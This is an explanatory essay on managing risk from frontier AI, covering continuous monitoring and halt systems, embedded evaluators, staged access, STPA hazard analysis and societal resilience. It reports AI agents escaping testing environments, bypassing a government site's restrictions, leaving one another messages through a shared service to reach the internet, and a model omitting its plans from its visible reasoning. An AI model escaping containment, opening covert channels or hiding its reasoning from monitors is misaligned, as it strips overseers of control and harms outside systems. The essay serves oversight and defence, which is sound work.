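### Constant monitoring and a fast halt

Reviewers judge a model and rely on that judgement until the next review, while continuous monitoring means repeatedly deciding whether to act on what the model is doing now. A lifeguard can rescue a struggling child without knowing how the child did in the last swimming test. Similarly, a monitor that stops any agent from contacting the internet doesn't need an up-to-date measure of the agent's ability.

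OpenAI described its version in November 2026. 日本時事新聞's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the company's main protections change as a model gains access to more systems.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff tools, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring |
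| Public release | Customers' own tasks and systems | Alignment, filters and later investigation of suspicious users |

Periodic checks remain part of the design. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Monitoring covers the time between reviews.

Some of the monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, while others look for warning signs in its internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can call in staff, as The Next Web explains. If a research model reaches the internet, the system should stop the work automatically.

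The halt runs through a central system that OpenAI calls Control Room. It cuts off a model's output at the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those computers briefly store their permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the models also stop if the system goes down, just as a train's brakes come on when their air pipe breaks.

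The September escape shows how much time such a system could save. According to TechSpot, an alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

Those hours matter more when many agents work at once. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A group of that size does 25,000 hours of work in two and a half hours, but only about 97 hours of work in 35 seconds. In the 15 minutes before an alert, it could do 2,500 hours of work. Once the halt takes seconds, a developer therefore has much more to gain from detecting trouble sooner than from halting faster.

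The decision to stop also has to come sooner. The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, and in June OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the evaluation continue, so a faster switch would not have helped. OpenAI's newer 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm addresses this problem more directly, because staff must now pause if they are still unsure when the time is up.

Such a rule needs accurate monitors. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day and its monitors wrongly flag one in 10,000. Staff would face 100 false alarms a day, or about one every 14 minutes, and would be tempted to dismiss them. Less sensitive monitors would miss more real trouble. Monitors may also miss a model that leaves its plans out of its written reasoning, as Astra was more likely to do than its predecessor.

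OpenAI's record is a reason to be cautious about what monitors catch. TechSpot reports that one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. In November, according to EconoTimes, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped testing environments. Many of the new controls came after the summer's incidents, so these cases are better evidence of why OpenAI needed them than of how well they work.

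### Estimating risk continuously

Monitors usually look for particular kinds of misbehaviour. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would keep an estimate of an AI system's overall risk. They define risk as expected harm:

*R* = Σ *L*(ω)*p*(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, *L* is the harm it would do and *p* is its probability. If a system has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage and a separate 0.1% chance of causing $50 million, its risk is $10,000 plus $50,000, or $60,000.

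The software would predict how the AI system will interact with its surroundings and measure how far events differ from the prediction. It would then estimate whether the data, the hardware or the model was the likely cause of the difference, revise its estimates, and restrict any part that used too much of an agreed risk budget. This is close to the "study" step that Deming preferred to "check", except that it would run continuously.

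Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees, but only under stated assumptions, and demonstrate the method on an illustrative example. Someone would still have to put a value on each harm. The design also assumes the underlying risks change slowly, so the software might at first treat a sudden gain in capability as an ordinary fluctuation.

A simpler design is enough for many organisations. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests quarterly or half-yearly reviews for public bodies, combined with rules that automatically tighten access or suspend a system when certain incidents occur or certain abilities appear. Xavier hasn't tested the scheme, but it seems proportionate for a tax office whose staff can correct a chatbot's mistakes. Quarterly reviews are too infrequent for a developer running thousands of agents.

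### Assessors inside the companies

Developers design their own monitors and decide what to tell the public about them. Outside assessors can check both, but they have usually seen only a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Assessors also need to see how staff use a model internally and respond to alarms.

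In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders can examine evidence that would be commercially sensitive or useful to criminals if the company published it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, though it can require redactions.

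OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access too. But the programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the other terms.

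| Assessor | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | The company's largest reinforcement learning run, including monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, with a team of six for four months | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees tell it |
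| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks from early December | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The restriction on Transluce is serious because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never intended for release by OpenAI. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could not publish the result, but it would still send its full report to the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

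Even with the better access at Anthropic, readers still have to rely on trust, because the company redacted parts of METR's assessment of its pace. But METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These arrangements don't give assessors the power to order a halt, but they can shorten the time before somebody recognises a problem and make it harder for a company to ignore one. A six-week visit will do less of this than a permanent team, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week visit with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

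### A head start for defenders

With staged access, a developer gives a new model to a few users before it reaches everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026. The company gave the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

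Anthropic announced that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. The maintainers fixed both. Mozilla reported that one new version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. These early results don't show how many of the flaws a previous model would have found with the same effort, and the small number found in curl doesn't settle that question.

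Maintainers repaired flaws more slowly than the model found them, and had fully patched fewer than 1% when Anthropic announced the project. Suppose a model finds 500 flaws a week and maintainers can repair 50. After four weeks, 1,800 flaws remain, and repairing them would take another 36 weeks even if the search stopped.

A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one, identify the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Mythos Preview had improved most at turning known flaws into working attacks. A browser that updates itself within days is in little danger from this, but a hospital scanner that needs its manufacturer's approval for every update might remain exposed for months.

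The length of the defenders' head start depends on the measure. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and it matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company attack, so by that measure the head start lasted only weeks. On Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, GPT-5.5 was about four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview. Either period was useful to a well-staffed software company, but even four months was probably too short for organisations with old equipment and few security staff.

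Staged access also depends on the leading developer choosing to wait and on its competitors being behind. It leaves out defenders who aren't on the list, but a longer list gives thieves more chances to steal access. Even so, an imperfect head start is better than none. OpenAI has similar schemes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, which give vetted experts stronger abilities than the public gets.

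### Unsafe interactions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs shook as they unfolded and the software treated the resulting sensor signal as a landing, shutting off the engines while the craft was still in the air. No part had broken, but the programmers had not been told to make the software ignore that brief signal.

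Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the constraints that the system must obey.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, including the orders that go out and the information that comes back.
3. For each order, they consider how it could be unsafe.
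4. They work out what could cause each unsafe order, or stop people from carrying out a safe one, and add the missing constraints.

Suppose a developer wants to test AI agents' hacking skills offline. The loss to prevent is damage to other people's computers, so the agents must act only on the test machines. The diagram includes the order "halt the test". The method lists four ways an order can be unsafe.

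| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff see an alert and decide to continue |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The halt also stops a program that is repairing a security hole |
| It comes at the wrong time | The test stops only after an agent has attacked an outside server |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff restart the test before closing every route to the internet |

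OpenAI's incidents in 2026 included three of these four failures. The diagram would also have shown a less obvious problem, which is that a service doing its normal job can connect agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart from one another and from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents in the July incident had access to an internal service that fetched software components. They saved files there, which let supposedly separate agents leave one another messages, and then used the same service to reach the internet.

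An analyst who drew those connections could have written constraints barring agents from saving anything where another agent can read it and barring the service from passing agents' requests to the internet. The analyst would not have needed an earlier case of agents leaving messages or a forecast of their hacking skills. But this is easy to see in hindsight, and a real diagram would contain hundreds of connections.

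*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety case for AI agents and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. This is encouraging, but the study was done on paper and doesn't show that STPA reduces accidents.

People can analyse only the connections they know about, and a more capable agent may find others. The method also doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, so a developer has to decide separately which to fix first. It works best when the developer also has its own strongest models attack the containment, since these attacks can reveal connections missing from the diagram.

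### Defences outside the laboratory

No developer controls every dangerous model. Competitors catch up, training becomes cheaper, and thieves may steal a model that its owner meant to keep private. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, therefore propose reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For the hospital break-in imagined earlier, these might be:

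- **Avoid:** Police pursue criminal groups, and governments make ransoms harder to collect.
- **Defend:** The hospital repairs known flaws and separates its medical equipment from its office computers.
- **Remedy:** Staff keep offline copies of patients' records and practise working on paper.

Remedies can limit the damage even if they don't prevent a single attack. If a hospital suffers one attack a year and needs 20 days to recover, it loses 20 days a year. If tested backups cut recovery to two days, it will lose only ten days a year even when attacks become five times as common.

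Bernardi and colleagues also describe a repeating process in which society assesses risks, chooses responses and carries them out. This improvement cycle can fall behind too, but it has more time because an ability usually appears in a few expensive models before spreading to others. Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), and argues that governments should use it to prepare. Amodei thinks American companies lead China by six to twelve months. If the buffer lasts that long, a bank can change its security rules in time, but a health service can't replace all its old computers.

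Narayanan and Kapoor go further and prefer resilience to restrictions on AI itself. One of their reasons is that a model often doesn't have enough information to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email about an unpaid invoice looks much the same whether the sender is an accountant or a fraudster. The recipient's email provider can better block the fraud because it has more information, such as where the message came from and how many other people received it. They also warn that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could create single points of failure, since one weakness in a widely used model would affect everyone who depends on it.

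This argument works well for fraud and for many cyberattacks, but it does not justify removing restrictions on a model that can do severe damage before defenders are ready. Project Glasswing combined the two approaches, because restricting the model gave software companies time to become more resilient.

### Harm that outruns defence

The main objection is that some harms spread faster than anyone can respond, or leave nobody able to recover. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before a vaccine was ready. An AI that had escaped human control might attack the systems people relied on to stop it.

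Supporters of resilience can reply that many defences work without a forecast of which ability comes next. A developer that prepares a filter for one dangerous ability may find that its model has gained another, but cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of many airborne diseases, whether they come from nature or a laboratory, and whether or not AI helped to make them. Similarly, offline backups protect a hospital from a flaw that nobody has discovered.

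That reply addresses surprise better than scale. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. A single case then leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air halves transmission, the tenth round has about 58 new cases. The outbreak is still growing, but doctors have more time to isolate patients and test treatments. To make it shrink, they would have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections, and a larger share if the disease were more contagious.

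Loss of control is harder to defend against, because the AI could adapt to the defences. Computers that can work offline and manual controls for power stations might slow it down, and would also be worth having for ordinary failures. But people who plan these defences have to assume that they can still contain the AI, and nobody knows whether they could contain a much more capable one.
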